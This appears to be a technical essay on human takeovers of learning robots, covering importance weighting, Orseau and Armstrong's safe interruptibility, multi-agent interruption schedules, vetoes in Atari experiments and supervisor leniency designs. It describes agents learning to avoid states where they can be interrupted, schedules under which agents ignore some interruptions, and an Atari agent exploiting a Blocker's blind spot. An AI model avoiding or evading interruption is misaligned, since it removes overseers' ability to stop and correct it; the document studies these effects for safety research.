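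People also disagree about how to describe the risk. Before the draw, the chance of failure on each slope rises from 10% to 13%, which may seem acceptable. After the draw, it is still 10% on most slopes but 70% on the few where the robot keeps control. A smaller κ exposes fewer people to the higher risk but doesn't lower the risk for those who are exposed. Someone who thinks it wrong to let a robot drive at a pedestrian when a human could stop it will still object if this happens only one time in twenty.

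Owen and Varian discuss the Lanarkshire milk experiment, which was meant to test whether a daily ration of milk improved schoolchildren's health and was analysed in a 1931 paper. Some schools gave the milk to the children who seemed to need it most. This may have been the best use of the milk, but it badly damaged the comparison between children who got milk and those who didn't. Owen and Varian suggest that a tie-breaker design, with a lottery only for children whose need was uncertain, might have been a good compromise. The suggestion applies only partly to robots, because a child who missed out on milk in the lottery would have lost much less than a pedestrian could.

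The company can reduce the risk before it uses a draw on public streets. It can test the robot in a simulator, then on a closed icy track with no one nearby, and then on real slopes at quiet times. It can also set κ to zero whenever the sensors detect a person. If people are present on 300 of the 1,000 slopes, this leaves a worst-case range 0.03 wide. Data from the 700 empty slopes can't narrow that range without a further assumption, because they don't show how the robot behaves when someone steps out in front of it.

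## Random interruption while the agent is learning

A keep probability lets a company evaluate a robot whose policy is fixed, but many robots continue learning while people supervise them. If the human always takes over in risky states, such a robot can learn wrong value estimates for those states and act on those estimates elsewhere.

Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, is a good example. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s,a) for every state and action. The entry estimates the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount γ between 0 and 1. When action a in state s earns a reward r and leads to state s′, the entry becomes

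(1 − α) · Q(s,a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′,a′)]

where the maximum is over all actions a′ in the next state. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the target in square brackets.

This update has no importance weight, so it never divides by zero. The robot can also learn from the human's actions, as long as an action has the same consequences whoever performs it. But an entry changes only when someone takes that action in that state. If the human always takes over on the icy slope and never drives straight down, the entry for driving straight down stays at its initial value.

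This guess spreads to other states, because the target uses the highest entry in the next state, whether or not anybody has tried that action. Suppose the best action in a takeover state is really worth 0.5, but the table still has a starting guess of 1 for an untried action. With a discount of 0.9 and no reward on the way in, the target for the state before it is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 instead of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. One step further back, the target is 0.81 instead of 0.405. A robot with a safe alternative worth 0.6 would head for the takeover state instead, and more data under the same takeover rule would never correct the error.

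A low guess has the opposite effect. If the untried action starts at 0 and the human's action is worth 0.3, the earlier target is 0.27, so the robot will avoid a route that is actually worth 0.45.

On the icy slope, the table would contain about 0.90 for creeping along the kerb, learned from 1,000 human descents. If the entry for driving straight down started at 1, the robot would drive straight down as soon as the supervisor left. If that entry started at 0, the robot would creep along the kerb, which happens to be the right choice.

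### The interruption scheme

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied when people can repeatedly interrupt a learning agent without distorting what it learns. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or earn more by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a human has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in. Those trips earn nothing, so the robot has more reason to stay indoors, even though its designers wanted it to prefer the outdoor job.

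Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- I(s) is the initiation function, which gives a number from 0 to 1 for whether the situation calls for an interruption. It could be 1 at the edge of a cliff, or when an operator presses a button.
- π^INT is the interruption policy, which the agent follows while interrupted. It might step back from the cliff or stop.
- θ is a cap on the probability of interruption, which can change over time. The actual probability is θ · I(s).

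In the formula for the executed policy b, g becomes θ·I and h becomes π^INT. In a state where I = 1, the agent keeps control with probability κ = 1 − θ, which shrinks as training goes on instead of staying constant. The scheme also makes a new draw at every step instead of one for the whole passage. This matters less here than in evaluation, because Q-learning updates one step at a time and can use a single uninterrupted step. The agent still needs several uninterrupted steps in a row to reach states deep inside R.

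θ doesn't describe how often the operator presses the button. Orseau and Armstrong define it as the probability that the agent obeys once the operator has pressed it. They warn that interrupting with probability one in some situations can prevent the agent from converging on the best policy, so θ has to stay below 1. Their guarantee is meant to hold for any interruption policy, including a human who always brakes.

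They also want θ to rise towards 1, so that interruptions become increasingly reliable. By their definition, a learner is safely interruptible if, for any I and π^INT, there is some such sequence of θ under which its own policy becomes optimal in the long run. They judge optimality from the situations the agent actually reaches, assuming that nobody will interrupt it again.

### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

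Trying every action isn't enough if the learning rule treats interruptions as part of the task. Orseau and Armstrong show this with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a gives 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, action a gives 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which gives 0.

With no interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and always choosing b in state 1 is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. When θ is at least 0.5, always choosing a is worth at most 1.75. An agent that accounts for the interruptions will therefore choose b and never enter the state where the human can interrupt it.

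Sarsa, another standard learning method, learns the value of the supervised system because its update replaces the maximum in Q-learning's target with the value of the action actually taken next, even if that action was forced. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by drawing the next action in the update from the agent's own policy, even when the human has control. In a takeover state, a shadow log would supply that action.

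Q-learning has this protection only if the log contains the executed action. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) points out that if the agent instead observes the action it chose before the modification, the intervention looks like part of the environment, and Q-learning will account for it. Suppose the robot proposes driving straight down, the human creeps along the kerb, and the software records the result under the robot's proposal. The entry for driving straight down will then approach 0.90, although its true success rate is 0.30.

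### How quickly θ can rise

A learner needs to explore, and interruptions can limit its exploration. The agents in this analysis are ε-greedy, which means they pick a random action with probability ε and otherwise pick the action with the highest entry. Orseau and Armstrong call an interrupted policy int-GLIE, where GLIE stands for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", if it meets two conditions. The agent's own policy must stop exploring in the limit, which requires ε to fall to zero. The executed policy must still take every action in every state infinitely often.

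Their Proposition 11 gives two schedules that meet both conditions. One depends on n, the number of visits to the state so far:

ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

where c and c′ are constants above 0 and no greater than 1. The other depends on the total number of steps, t:

ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t

The proof for the first schedule looks at one way for an action to occur: nobody interrupts, the agent explores, and it happens to pick that action out of m possible ones. On visit n, the probability of this is at least

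(1/m) · ε · (1 − θ) = c·c′/(m·n)

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the expected number of tries is infinite. A version of the Borel–Cantelli lemma then implies that the action occurs infinitely often with probability one. This argument depends on how fast ε and 1 − θ fall. If both fell as 1/n, their product would fall as 1/n², and the sum would converge to about 1.64.

The proof for the second schedule relies on the agent being able to get from any state to any other within a limited number of steps on average. The chance that it does so by lucky, uninterrupted exploration falls as a power of 1/log t. This decline is slow enough that the chances sum to infinity over time, whatever the power.

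By Theorem 14, Q-learning is safely interruptible if the interrupted policy is int-GLIE and θ rises to 1 in every state. Infinite exploration makes every entry converge to its true value, and the agent's policy then becomes optimal because it increasingly picks the action with the highest entry. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and learning rates whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum. Using α = 1/k on the k-th update of an entry satisfies the learning-rate condition.

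With that learning rate, the first try of an action completely replaces its starting guess. Errors in the entries for earlier states take longer to correct. If the earlier state in the example has already had 1,000 updates towards 0.9, another 1,000 updates towards the correct value of 0.45 lower its entry only to 0.675.

### The schedule in numbers

Take the schedule based on visits, with c = c′ = 1, and a state with four actions where I = 1:

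| Visits so far | Chance of no interruption on the latest visit | Expected uninterrupted visits | Guaranteed expected tries of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 19 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 62 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 199 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,999 | 3.6 |

Over 1,000 visits, this schedule leaves slightly more visits uninterrupted than a constant keep probability of 0.05 does. But half of the uninterrupted visits occur in the first 250 visits, when the agent has learned the least.

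The last column is a lower bound from the proof. Of the 199 uninterrupted visits in 10,000, the agent explores at random on only about 10 and picks whichever action looks best on the rest. The schedule therefore corrects overestimates much better than underestimates. An overestimated action looks attractive, so the agent will probably try it within the first few visits. If an action never looks best and the human never takes it, only random exploration can lead to it being tried, and there is about an 8% chance that it is still untried after 10,000 visits. Doubling the guarantee of 2.4 tries would take nearly 180 million visits.

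The schedule based on log t is even slower. With c′ = 1, an agent would still ignore 7% of interruptions after a million steps and would need about 10⁴³ steps to reach 1%.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could approach 1 faster. Their proof allows a somewhat faster approach, because it only requires that the product of ε and 1 − θ fall no faster than 1/n. With ε = 1/n^(1/4) and θ = 1 − 1/n^(3/4), the guarantee after 10,000 visits is still 2.4 tries of each action, but the expected number of uninterrupted visits drops from 199 to 37. The robot would act at random on about a quarter of those visits, compared with 5% under the original schedule, so the faster schedule is not obviously better on ice.

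### Irreversible harm and the off switch

The guarantee for Q-learning assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other state. This can still hold if a robot tips over, because someone can pick it up, but it fails if the robot destroys itself or kills a pedestrian. The theorem therefore doesn't cover irreversible harm, which gives people the strongest reason to take over.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a result without that assumption, for an idealised agent that no computer could run, in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. The agent's schedule is θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1). The guarantee is weaker because it covers only the average shortfall over time, and it doesn't protect against irreversible mistakes. The optimal policy in the comparison starts from the agent's own history, so an agent that permanently breaks a wheel counts as optimal if it then does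 the best it can on three wheels.

If the human never takes some of the actions, the expected number of uninterrupted visits also has to be infinite. If each uninterrupted visit had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the schedule in the table would lead to about two catastrophes in the first million visits, and the total would keep growing, but more and more slowly.

Letting an agent ignore some interruptions fits badly with the ordinary purpose of an off switch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as human operators' ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point. An agent that ignores even 1% of interruptions doesn't meet that definition. Orseau and Armstrong's safe interruptibility concerns what the agent learns. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS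 Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) similarly describes it as research on algorithms that neither seek out nor prevent interruptions, and distinguishes it from methods that block unsafe actions.

A company could get some of the benefit of both by training the robot with θ below 1 on a closed icy track and setting θ to 1 on public streets. Orseau and Armstrong note that adding interruptions is easy once an agent has already learned the best policy. It is difficult when the agent has to keep learning because its environment changes. If the ice on the streets becomes worse than the ice on the track, the entry for driving straight down will be out of date, and it won't be corrected because nobody will take that action.

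### Infinite exploration and overlap

Neither overlap nor infinite exploration implies the other. If 1 − θ = 1/n², every visit has a positive chance of being uninterrupted, so overlap holds. But the expected number of uninterrupted visits stays below 1.65, and Q-learning can permanently keep a wrong Q-table entry. Conversely, if the human always takes over on the first million visits and the company then switches to the square-root schedule, the robot will explore infinitely often, but the log of those first million visits has no overlap.

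The square-root schedule gives overlap at every visit, so in principle a company could also use the log for evaluation. An uninterrupted visit gets a weight of 1/(1 − θ) = √n, which reaches 100 by visit 10,000. For a fixed policy, the average squared weight over those visits is about 67, compared with about 50 for a constant keep probability that produces the same number of uninterrupted visits. Halving the standard error takes 16 times as many visits.

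A changing policy makes evaluation even harder, because most of the uninterrupted visits come from early versions of the robot and the company wants to know about the latest one. The analyst could still use the training log by reweighting the actions to match the latest version, but this requires the executed policy's action probabilities for each visit. Without those probabilities, it would be simpler to stop the learning and run a separate trial with a constant keep probability.

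### Several agents learning together

Interrupting one agent can change what another learns. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the car in front, often takes over to brake, but he is afraid to do so when Bob's car is close behind. Because Adam's braking slows both cars down, Bob's car learns to follow too closely, and Adam becomes too afraid to brake even though nobody has disabled his controls.

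With several learners, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, and learning may not converge. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore replace the requirement that an agent become optimal with two conditions, which they call dynamic safe interruptibility. First, under some sequence of θ rising to 1, the agents must try every joint action (one action for each agent) infinitely often in every state. Second, given the current tables, the state and the action, the next update must not depend on θ.

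Q-learning meets the second condition if every agent can see what all the others did, but not if each agent sees only its own action. In the paper's counterexample, two agents each receive a reward of 1 if they choose the same option and 0 otherwise. Interruptions force the first agent to choose option 0 and the second to choose option 1. If the second agent also prefers option 1 when left alone, it chooses option 0 with probability (ε/2)·(1 − θ). With ε = 0.2, the first agent's choice of option 0 is rewarded 10% of the time without interruptions and 1% of the time with θ = 0.9. The first agent can't tell that interruptions caused the difference.

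Their solution is to tell every agent, after each step, whether any agent was interrupted, and to delete the steps where one was. They prove that, for a given state, action and set of tables, the remaining steps have the same distribution of outcomes as they would without interruptions.

The company should delete only the interrupted steps, not whole episodes. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example where deleting whole episodes biases the learned values. Something similar could happen to the delivery robot. Suppose one route leads to the icy slope on half of its trips. The robot succeeds on 30% of the trips that reach the slope and 80% of the others, or 55% overall. A second route succeeds 65% of the time. If the human takes over on every slope and the company deletes those episodes, the first route appears to succeed 80% of the time and wrongly looks better than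 the second. Deleting only the interrupted steps keeps the record of how often the first route leads to the slope.

Even deleting single steps works only if the interruption doesn't depend on the result of the step. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that if interruptions happen only when an action leads to a particular state, deleting those steps makes that state look less likely than it is. A human who waits to see whether the robot slides before taking over would cause this problem. If θ = 1, deleting the interrupted steps leaves the agent no data from the takeover states.

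### An error in the published schedule

El Mhamdi and colleagues adapt the square-root schedule to m agents (m now counts agents, not actions). They print

ε = c/n^(1/m) and θ = 1 − c′/n^(1/m)

and the conference version by El Mhamdi and colleagues has the same formula. It appears to be a mistake. Their proof considers visits on which all m agents explore and nobody interrupts any of them, which has probability

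ε^m · (1 − θ)^m = (c·c′)^m / n²

According to the proof, this falls like 1/n, but it falls like 1/n², so the sum is finite. With c = c′ = 1, such visits would happen only 1.64 times in total on average. A joint action that needs all the agents to explore at once would eventually stop occurring, and the agents would not explore infinitely often.

Replacing the m-th root with the 2m-th root repairs the proof. The probability is then (c·c′)^m / n, and for a single agent the schedule becomes the square-root one that Orseau and Armstrong use. The printed formula would instead give a single agent 1/n. The correction makes interruptions considerably less reliable:

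| Number of agents | Interruptions each agent ignores at visit 10,000, as printed | The same, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 16% | 40% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |

The alternative schedule, θ = 1 − c′/log t, needs no correction, because the sum is infinite for any power of 1/log t. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that both schedules are very slow. They designed the schedules for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and they suggest that faster schedules may work in practice.

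El Mhamdi and colleagues report no experiments that would test this. In the published NIPS reviews (2017), one referee asked for some and objected that the analysis covers only agents that store their values in tables. Most modern robots use neural networks, which estimate the value of an untried action from similar cases. The researchers warn that a network may fit too closely to the states where interruptions push the agents. They suggest training it more often on data from agents that nobody has interrupted for a long time, but do not test this.

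## Delayed, action-level and shared takeovers

Leaving the robot in control for a whole passage is one way to get its behaviour back into the log. A supervisor could also let it drive for a few seconds before stepping in, block only some of its actions, or steer together with it. A company with several supervisors may also find that some of them take over less readily than others. Each arrangement restores overlap for different actions:

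| Arrangement | What the robot carries out | What the log gains | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random delay | The agent's actions for a random time, then the human's | The agent's behaviour up to the longest common delay | Everything after that |
| Veto | The agent's action if the human allows it, otherwise a replacement | The results of allowed actions and a list of blocked ones | The results of blocked actions |
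| Shared control | A mixture of both commands | The results of the mixtures | The results of the agent's own commands |
| Supervisors with different thresholds | The agent's or the human's action, depending on who is on duty | The agent's behaviour wherever at least one supervisor leaves it in control | Its behaviour where they all take over |

### Random delays

Suppose the robot needs ten seconds to drive down the icy slope. When it reaches the top, a computer randomly picks a delay of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 seconds, each equally likely, and the human takes over when the delay runs out. The log records the delay along with what the robot and the human did.

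Treat each second as one step, and write G(d) for the probability that the delay is at least d seconds. Starting from the top of the slope, s₁, the probability of logging a particular sequence of d steps under the agent's control is

G(d) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · … · π(a_d|s_d) · P(s_{d+1}|s_d,a_d)

Without a supervisor, the probability of the same sequence would be identical except that it would not include the factor G(d). The weight for surviving d steps is therefore 1/G(d), and deliveries with a shorter delay get a weight of zero.

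| Seconds under the robot's control | G(d) | Deliveries out of 1,000 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 800 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 600 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 400 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 200 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 0 | None |

The log is now enough to estimate how often the robot crashes in its first four seconds on ice. If it crashes in 40 of the 200 deliveries with a four-second delay, the estimate is 40 × 5/1,000 = 20%. The robot can then succeed on at most 80% of slopes, so its value lies between 0.855 and 0.935. The range is 0.08 wide because 8% of all deliveries are still undecided after four seconds.

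Allowing longer delays helps only if they occur often enough. Drawing again every second would give overlap for the whole descent, but complete descents would be rare, as with the earlier step-by-step draws. The keep probability is a special case of a random delay, with the delay either zero or the length of the whole passage.

Random delays can also cause many failures. Suppose each second of delay lowers the success rate on the slope by five percentage points, from 90% with no delay to 70% after four seconds. The trial then causes about 100 extra failures in 1,000 slope deliveries. A keep probability of 0.05 causes about 30 and identifies the robot's success rate on the whole slope. Delays make more sense if the first few seconds are fairly safe, or if the company wants to know how late a human can take over and still save the parcel. The company can estimate that directly from the log,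 which has 200 deliveries for each delay.

The weight is correct only if the delay doesn't depend on how the robot is doing. A computer should draw the delay, much as one drew the human's starting frames in *FailPoint-X*. UniIntervene++, Lin and colleagues' robot-training system, regularly reserves a window in which the robot acts without assistance, but it lengthens the window after several good results in a row and shortens it after unsafe ones. A human takeover or stalled progress can also end a window early. This is sensible for training, but the longest windows will tend to come from the robot's better periods.

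To see how large the bias can be, suppose the robot starts to skid in 80 of the 200 deliveries with a four-second delay, and would crash in half of those. If the supervisor takes over at every skid, the other 120 deliveries contain no crashes, so the estimated crash rate is zero instead of 20%.

### Vetoes

With a veto, the human looks at each action the agent proposes and replaces only the unacceptable ones. The takeover now depends on the proposal as well as the state, so the earlier formula for the executed policy no longer applies. Write B(s) for the probability that the human blocks the agent's proposal in state s. The executed policy is

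b(a|s) = π(a|s) · 1{a is allowed in s} + B(s) · h(a|s)

where h is the policy the human uses to pick replacements. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, study a system of this form, with an automatic backup policy in the human's place.

For an allowed action, b is at least as large as π, so overlap holds. For a blocked action, b is B(s)·h(a|s), which is zero unless the human sometimes picks that action as a replacement. A supervisor who has just blocked a fast descent, for example, is unlikely to choose one as the replacement.

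Suppose a different robot chooses between several speeds at the top of the slope, and the passage is a single decision. The human blocks 70% of its choices as too fast. The other 30% go ahead, and the robot succeeds on 65% of those descents. Its value is

0.855 + 0.1 × (0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × x) = 0.8745 + 0.07x

where x is its success rate at the blocked speeds. The worst-case range runs from 0.8745 to 0.9445. It is 0.07 wide, compared with 0.10 when the human takes over every time. Using 65% as the robot's success rate for the whole slope would be a mistake, because the human let it go ahead only at the speeds that looked safe.

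Vetoes narrow the range less when a passage involves many decisions. If the human blocks 10% of all proposals and each descent involves 20 proposals, only about 12% of descents contain no veto, and the range is about 0.088 wide.

Wagener and colleagues prove a general version of this. They define a pessimistic value, in which the first blocked proposal brings a penalty R and ends all further reward. If P is the probability that the agent triggers a block (giving less weight to later blocks) and γ is the discount, the agent's true value exceeds the pessimistic one by between

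R · P and (R + 1/(1 − γ)) · P

These limits are P/(1 − γ) apart. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the total is at most 1/(1 − γ), so a share P of that maximum is unknown. In the single-decision example, P is 0.07.

### Blocked actions in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested vetoes on agents learning to play three Atari games. They chose one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner.

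The researchers slowed the games down, and one of them watched every frame for about 4.5 hours. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher sent a safe one to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty. The system stored every state and proposed action, with a label for whether the researcher had blocked the action. The team used these labels to train a "Blocker", a neural network that imitated the researcher's decisions. The Blocker then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours with the game at full speed.

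Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the death rate in Road Runner fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier Road Runner Blocker failed after 16 million frames, when the agent learned to let its pursuer kill it in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker didn't detect the danger. The agent could then earn more points by replaying part of the level.

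That failure was easy to find because the Blocker had allowed the action, so the deaths appeared in the data. It is much harder to notice when a supervisor blocks an action that would have been fine, because the log contains no result for that action.

Saunders and colleagues also used the blocked proposals to estimate how often the agent would have caused a catastrophe without oversight. After learning Pong, the agent still attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 games, and they used that as their estimate. This is reasonable in Pong, where the catastrophe is the paddle reaching a certain position on the screen and the agent's next move decides whether it gets there. It wouldn't work on the slope, where a proposal doesn't determine the outcome.

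Even in Pong, the estimate is imperfect. The researchers set the Blocker to avoid missing catastrophes even if that meant some false alarms, so some blocked moves may have been harmless. The rate also fell from 0.012 attempts per game while the agent was learning to 0.003 after the researchers switched learning off. A company that wants to judge a finished robot therefore shouldn't count the proposals the robot made during training.

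Vetoes require a lot of human attention when dangerous proposals are rare. In Pong, the researcher needed 0.8 seconds per observation, about one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples, for a total of 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or 4.4 hours. Saunders and colleagues calculate that collecting 120 examples would take 110 days if the agent attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations.

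### A safe record under vetoes

An agent can stay safe throughout training because its unsafe actions are vetoed, then act dangerously when the vetoes stop. Wagener and colleagues trained a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, that had to keep part of its body within a set height range. In one version, a simple rule predicted the height after each proposed action and intervened if it would be out of range. The robot never broke the height limit in training, but it was consistently unsafe once the researchers removed the rule.

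They suspect that in some states the rule blocked every available action, so the robot couldn't learn a safe alternative from the penalties. Robots trained with a rule that looked several steps ahead stayed safe on their own. Telling the two cases apart required running the robots without supervision, which is acceptable in a simulator.

### Other ways of replacing an action

The log's contents also depend on how the system enforces the veto. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes three methods. Action masking limits the agent to safe actions from the start, so there are no blocked proposals to record, and the company would have to query the unmasked agent to find out what it would have done. Action replacement swaps an unsafe proposal for a safe action, as in the Atari experiments. Action projection picks the safe action closest to the proposal,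 like the earlier speed limiter, so the log will contain many descents at exactly 10 km/h and none at 15.

Another option is to ask the agent to try again. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail for AI agents that operate a computer. When the guardrail blocks an action, it returns a short explanation, and the agent proposes a new action from the same state, up to a fixed number of tries.

Suppose the slope robot redraws its speed until the human allows it, so that all 1,000 descents take place at allowed speeds. The executed policy picks each of these speeds 1/0.3 times as often as the agent would, so each descent gets a weight of 0.3. If 650 succeed, they add 650 × 0.3 = 195 weighted successes, the same as before. The estimate is more precise because it uses more descents, but the range is still 0.07 wide. If the robot receives an explanation, as in *OSGuard*, its later proposals also respond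 to a message it would never get when driving alone, so only its first proposal is a sample from π.

Training methods differ in which action they learn from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on the executed action. *RECREG* (2026) describes an earlier method, Recovery RL, that treats the proposed action as if the robot had executed it. This discourages the agent from continually proposing actions that look rewarding but get blocked.

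Learning about blocked actions directly requires letting some of them through. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its safety rule as data arrive. It needs data from both inside and outside the allowed set, so it must trade safety against exploration. On the slope, the company could let each blocked choice go ahead with probability 0.05. About 35 of the 700 blocked descents would then go ahead, each with a weight of 20, and overlap would hold at every speed. If the robot succeeds on 15% of these and the human would have succeeded on 90%, there would be about 26 extra failures.

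### Shared control

In shared control, the human adjusts the robot's command instead of replacing it. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, write the executed action as

a = (1 − α) · a_robot + α · a_human

where α is the strength of the correction. At α = 1 this is a full takeover, and at α = 0 the robot drives alone.

Suppose there is an obstacle straight ahead. The robot would steer 20 degrees to the left, and the human 20 degrees to the right. With α = 0.5, the blend is

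0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 20 = 0

so the robot drives straight into the obstacle, which neither of them would have done. With α = 0.25, the blend is 10 degrees to the left. The robot supplies three quarters of the command, but the log never shows what happens at 20 degrees. The executed policy gives the robot's own action probability zero, and overlap fails.

Some randomness in the steering creates overlap in theory, but too little to use in a log of any realistic length. If both steering angles vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the blend at α = 0.25 has a standard deviation of about 1.6 degrees. An angle of 20 degrees to the left is then more than six standard deviations from the average, so the chance of steering at least that far left is less than one in a billion.

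Overlap holds where the human gives the same command as the robot or no command. Elsewhere, varying α at random restores overlap only if α is sometimes exactly zero, and the probability that it is zero is a keep probability. Small values of α produce actions close to the robot's own, which could support an estimate based on smoothness, though the earlier doubts about ice still apply.

Recording the robot's commands separately solves only part of the problem. Pathak and Krishna used simulated users in two tasks to study whether a robot that has learned from several people can forget one of them. Their log stored the robot's own action next to each correction. When users took over completely, retraining on the other users' sessions in the original order came as close to the right robot as random variation in training allows. When users nudged the robot with α = 0.3, the same method ended 1.5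 times as far from the right robot as random variation would explain in one task and 1.7 times as far in the other.

Rebuilding the corrections from the recorded robot actions removed only some of this error, because the forgotten user had also influenced which situations the other users corrected. Evaluation has the same problem, because joint steering also changes which states a shadow log covers.

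### Differences between supervisors

A company may already have some of the randomness it needs, because its supervisors disagree. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010) showed in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* that several fixed rules can together act like a random one. They applied this to online advertising. If a website always shows a certain visitor ad A on one day and ad B on the next, and the visits on both days are alike, the combined log can be treated as if the website had chosen between them by coin toss.

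To prove this, write b_t for the policy in round t and average over all T rounds:

b̄(a|s) = (1/T) · Σ b_t(a|s)

The expected total in each round is a sum over actions, weighted by b_t. If every round draws its states and results from the same distribution, averaging these sums over the rounds gives a single sum weighted by b̄, the average of the b_t. The importance weight is therefore π/b̄, even if every b_t is deterministic.

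Suppose a cautious supervisor takes over on slopes with a difficulty score above 0.6, and a relaxed one only above 0.9. The icy slope scores 0.8. If the company assigns a random 10% of deliveries to the relaxed supervisor, the robot drives down about 100 of the 1,000 icy slopes and succeeds 30 times. Each descent gets a weight of 10, so the estimate is

(8,550 + 30 × 10) / 10,000 = 0.885

which is correct. The result is the same as with a keep probability of 0.1, and nobody has to stop a supervisor from intervening. There would still be no overlap on slopes scoring above 0.9, where both supervisors take over.

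When the probabilities in b̄ are unknown, Strehl and colleagues estimate them from the log and set a minimum, τ, on the estimates so that no weight exceeds 1/τ. If the estimated probabilities are correct and rewards are never negative, the result is on average no higher than the true value, but it can be far too low, as with plain weighting.

### When the cautious supervisor gets the hard routes

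As noted earlier, who is on duty must not depend on how difficult the delivery is. Take the earlier mix of slopes, where the robot succeeds on 10% of the 500 hard ones and 50% of the 500 mild ones, or 30% overall. The cautious supervisor takes over on all of these slopes and the relaxed one on none, and each supervises 500:

| Assignment | Hard slopes driven by the robot | Mild slopes driven by the robot | Robot's successes | Estimated success rate |
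|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 250 | 250 | 25 + 125 = 150 | 30% |
| Cautious supervisor gets 90% of hard slopes and 10% of mild ones | 50 | 450 | 5 + 225 = 230 | 46% |

In both cases, the robot drives on half of the slopes, so an analyst who ignores difficulty gives each descent a weight of 2. Under the second assignment, the analyst estimates the robot's value as 0.855 + 0.1 × 0.46 = 0.901, instead of 0.885. A company that needs 0.90 would therefore wrongly remove its supervisors.

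Recording the difficulty can correct this. The robot drives on 10% of hard slopes and 90% of mild ones, so the weights are 10 and 1/0.9. The weighted successes are 5 × 10 + 225/0.9 = 300, which gives the correct 30%. But if the cautious supervisor handles every hard slope, those slopes have no overlap, and we can only narrow the robot's value to between 0.88 and 0.93.

Economists use differences between decision-makers in a similar way. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, discuss patent examiners, some of whom grant patents more readily than others. The US patent office first sends applications to specialist groups according to their technology. Assignment within a group is effectively random, so researchers compare examiners only with colleagues in the same group at the same time. A company could likewise compare supervisors who work at the same depot on the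 same shift.

The assignment must also affect the outcome only through the decision. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention that this condition would fail if examiners also gave firms advice. In the robot example, it would fail if the relaxed supervisor lowered the speed limit before every slope.

According to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, people training a robot with HIL-SERL intervene often at first and less as it improves. Pooling early and late sessions needs the same caution, because it would mix data from a poor robot that rarely had control with data from a better one that often did.

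Even random assignment isn't enough if supervisors react to things missing from the log. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, study the same problem in bail decisions, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether they would commit another crime. Applied to two supervisors, their formula for the robot's success rate divides the difference between the supervisors in the share of slopes where the robot drives and succeeds by the difference in the share where it drives at all.

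Suppose half of the slopes have black ice that the sensors miss. The robot would succeed on 10% of those and 50% of the others. The cautious supervisor always takes over, while the relaxed one takes over only on black ice. Under the relaxed supervisor, the robot drives on half of all slopes and succeeds on a quarter of all slopes. Under the cautious one, both shares are zero. The formula gives a success rate of 0.25/0.5 = 50%, but the robot's true rate across all slopes is 30%.

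The formula is exact only if the slopes on which the supervisors disagree are no easier or harder for the robot than other slopes that look the same in the log. Chen, Li and Mao consider such conditions too strong for many applications, and derive bounds for cases where the conditions fail. In this example, the relaxed supervisor's deliveries show that the robot succeeds on between 25% and 75% of slopes, so its value is between 0.88 and 0.93. Adding a supervisor who sometimes leaves the robot in control on black ice would narrow that range, but adding another cautious one would not.
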